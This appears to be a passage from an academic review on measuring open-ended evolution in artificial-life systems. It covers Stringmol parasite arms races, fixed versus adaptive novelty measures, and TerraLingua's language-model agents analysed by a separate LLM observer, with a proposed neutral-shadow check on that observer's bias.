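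Their evidence comes from Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings that act as small programs. When two strings bind, one may copy the other, sometimes with errors. A parasite gets copied but does not copy its partner. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg had studied how complex ways of replicating evolve under pressure from parasites in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021).

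Stepney and Hickinbotham analysed eight long runs in which the strings were spread over a grid, originally to test whether spatial separation protects replicators from parasites. It did, but the arms race between them also produced a range of other innovations. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures, mainly non-neutral activity, and then needed others designed for particular innovations. The general measures therefore missed important details in this one system, though some general measure may still have been able to detect that something new was happening.

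Bedau and colleagues had already replied to the third premise. A major innovation often disturbs the levels below it, so a measure can register its effects without having a category for it. For example, counters for individual types of cell would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life began. This supports using fixed measures to detect that a major innovation has occurred, though they would not identify what it was.

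Hughes and colleagues reject the conclusion and believe that researchers can and should quantify open-endedness. Their observer's model changes with every artefact, so the first premise does not require a model that stays the same. But they require the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system. If that measure compares still pictures, the observer, however much it learns, may miss a creature that moves in a new way.

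At the 2015 workshop, David Ackley proposed another way to avoid choosing the components beforehand. Researchers would look for elements that are almost perfectly correlated across space, treat those as candidate components, follow them over time, and repeat the process at different scales. This could identify groups that had begun to act as units. The method still assumes that anything important holds together in space, so it would miss an innovation spread across many separate organisms.

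Changing the measure can also make systems harder to compare. Hickinbotham argued at the same workshop that measures let researchers compare systems and show that a new one is better. That is difficult if each system has its own measures, and if those are devised after someone has looked at the results, a researcher can nearly always find something that increased. Stepney and Hickinbotham themselves recommend starting with general measures and then moving to specific ones, which keeps a common basis for comparison.

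The argument is therefore strongest against the conclusion that a world has stopped innovating. A flat score does not prove this, because the innovation may be in something the score doesn't measure. The argument gives less reason to distrust a fixed measure over a short run, since the second premise is only that the system will eventually leave the model. An automated search has to stop each run at some point.

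### TerraLingua's outside observer

*TerraLingua* describes an attempt to analyse novelty without choosing its dimensions beforehand. Its organisms are language-model agents on a grid that gather energy, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that stay in the world after they die and can preserve their discoveries. Later agents can read and change these texts.

A separate language-model system, the AI Anthropologist, reads the records of the run. It labels what individual agents do, analyses groups, tracks how texts develop from earlier ones, and compiles the results in figures and written reports. The researchers describe cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts that branch as agents build on them. They trace differences between runs to particular innovations and forms of organisation.

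In TerraLingua, the Anthropologist has no influence on which agents survive, so no selection pushes them towards behaviour that it overrates. A search that breeds from the candidates a judge scores highest tends to find ones the judge has scored wrongly, as happened with the fooling images.

The observer's vocabulary is much wider than a list of counters, but it still comes from training. A language model may describe unfamiliar behaviour as norms, government or division of labour because these ideas from human societies are the nearest it has. The agents were also trained on human writing, so they may be repeating institutions described there. Researchers could check the observer's reports by giving it unlabelled records from both the original run and a neutral shadow, in which agents die and reproduce at random. If it reported just as much cultural progress in the neutral shadow, its reports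 would be poor evidence that selection had produced any.
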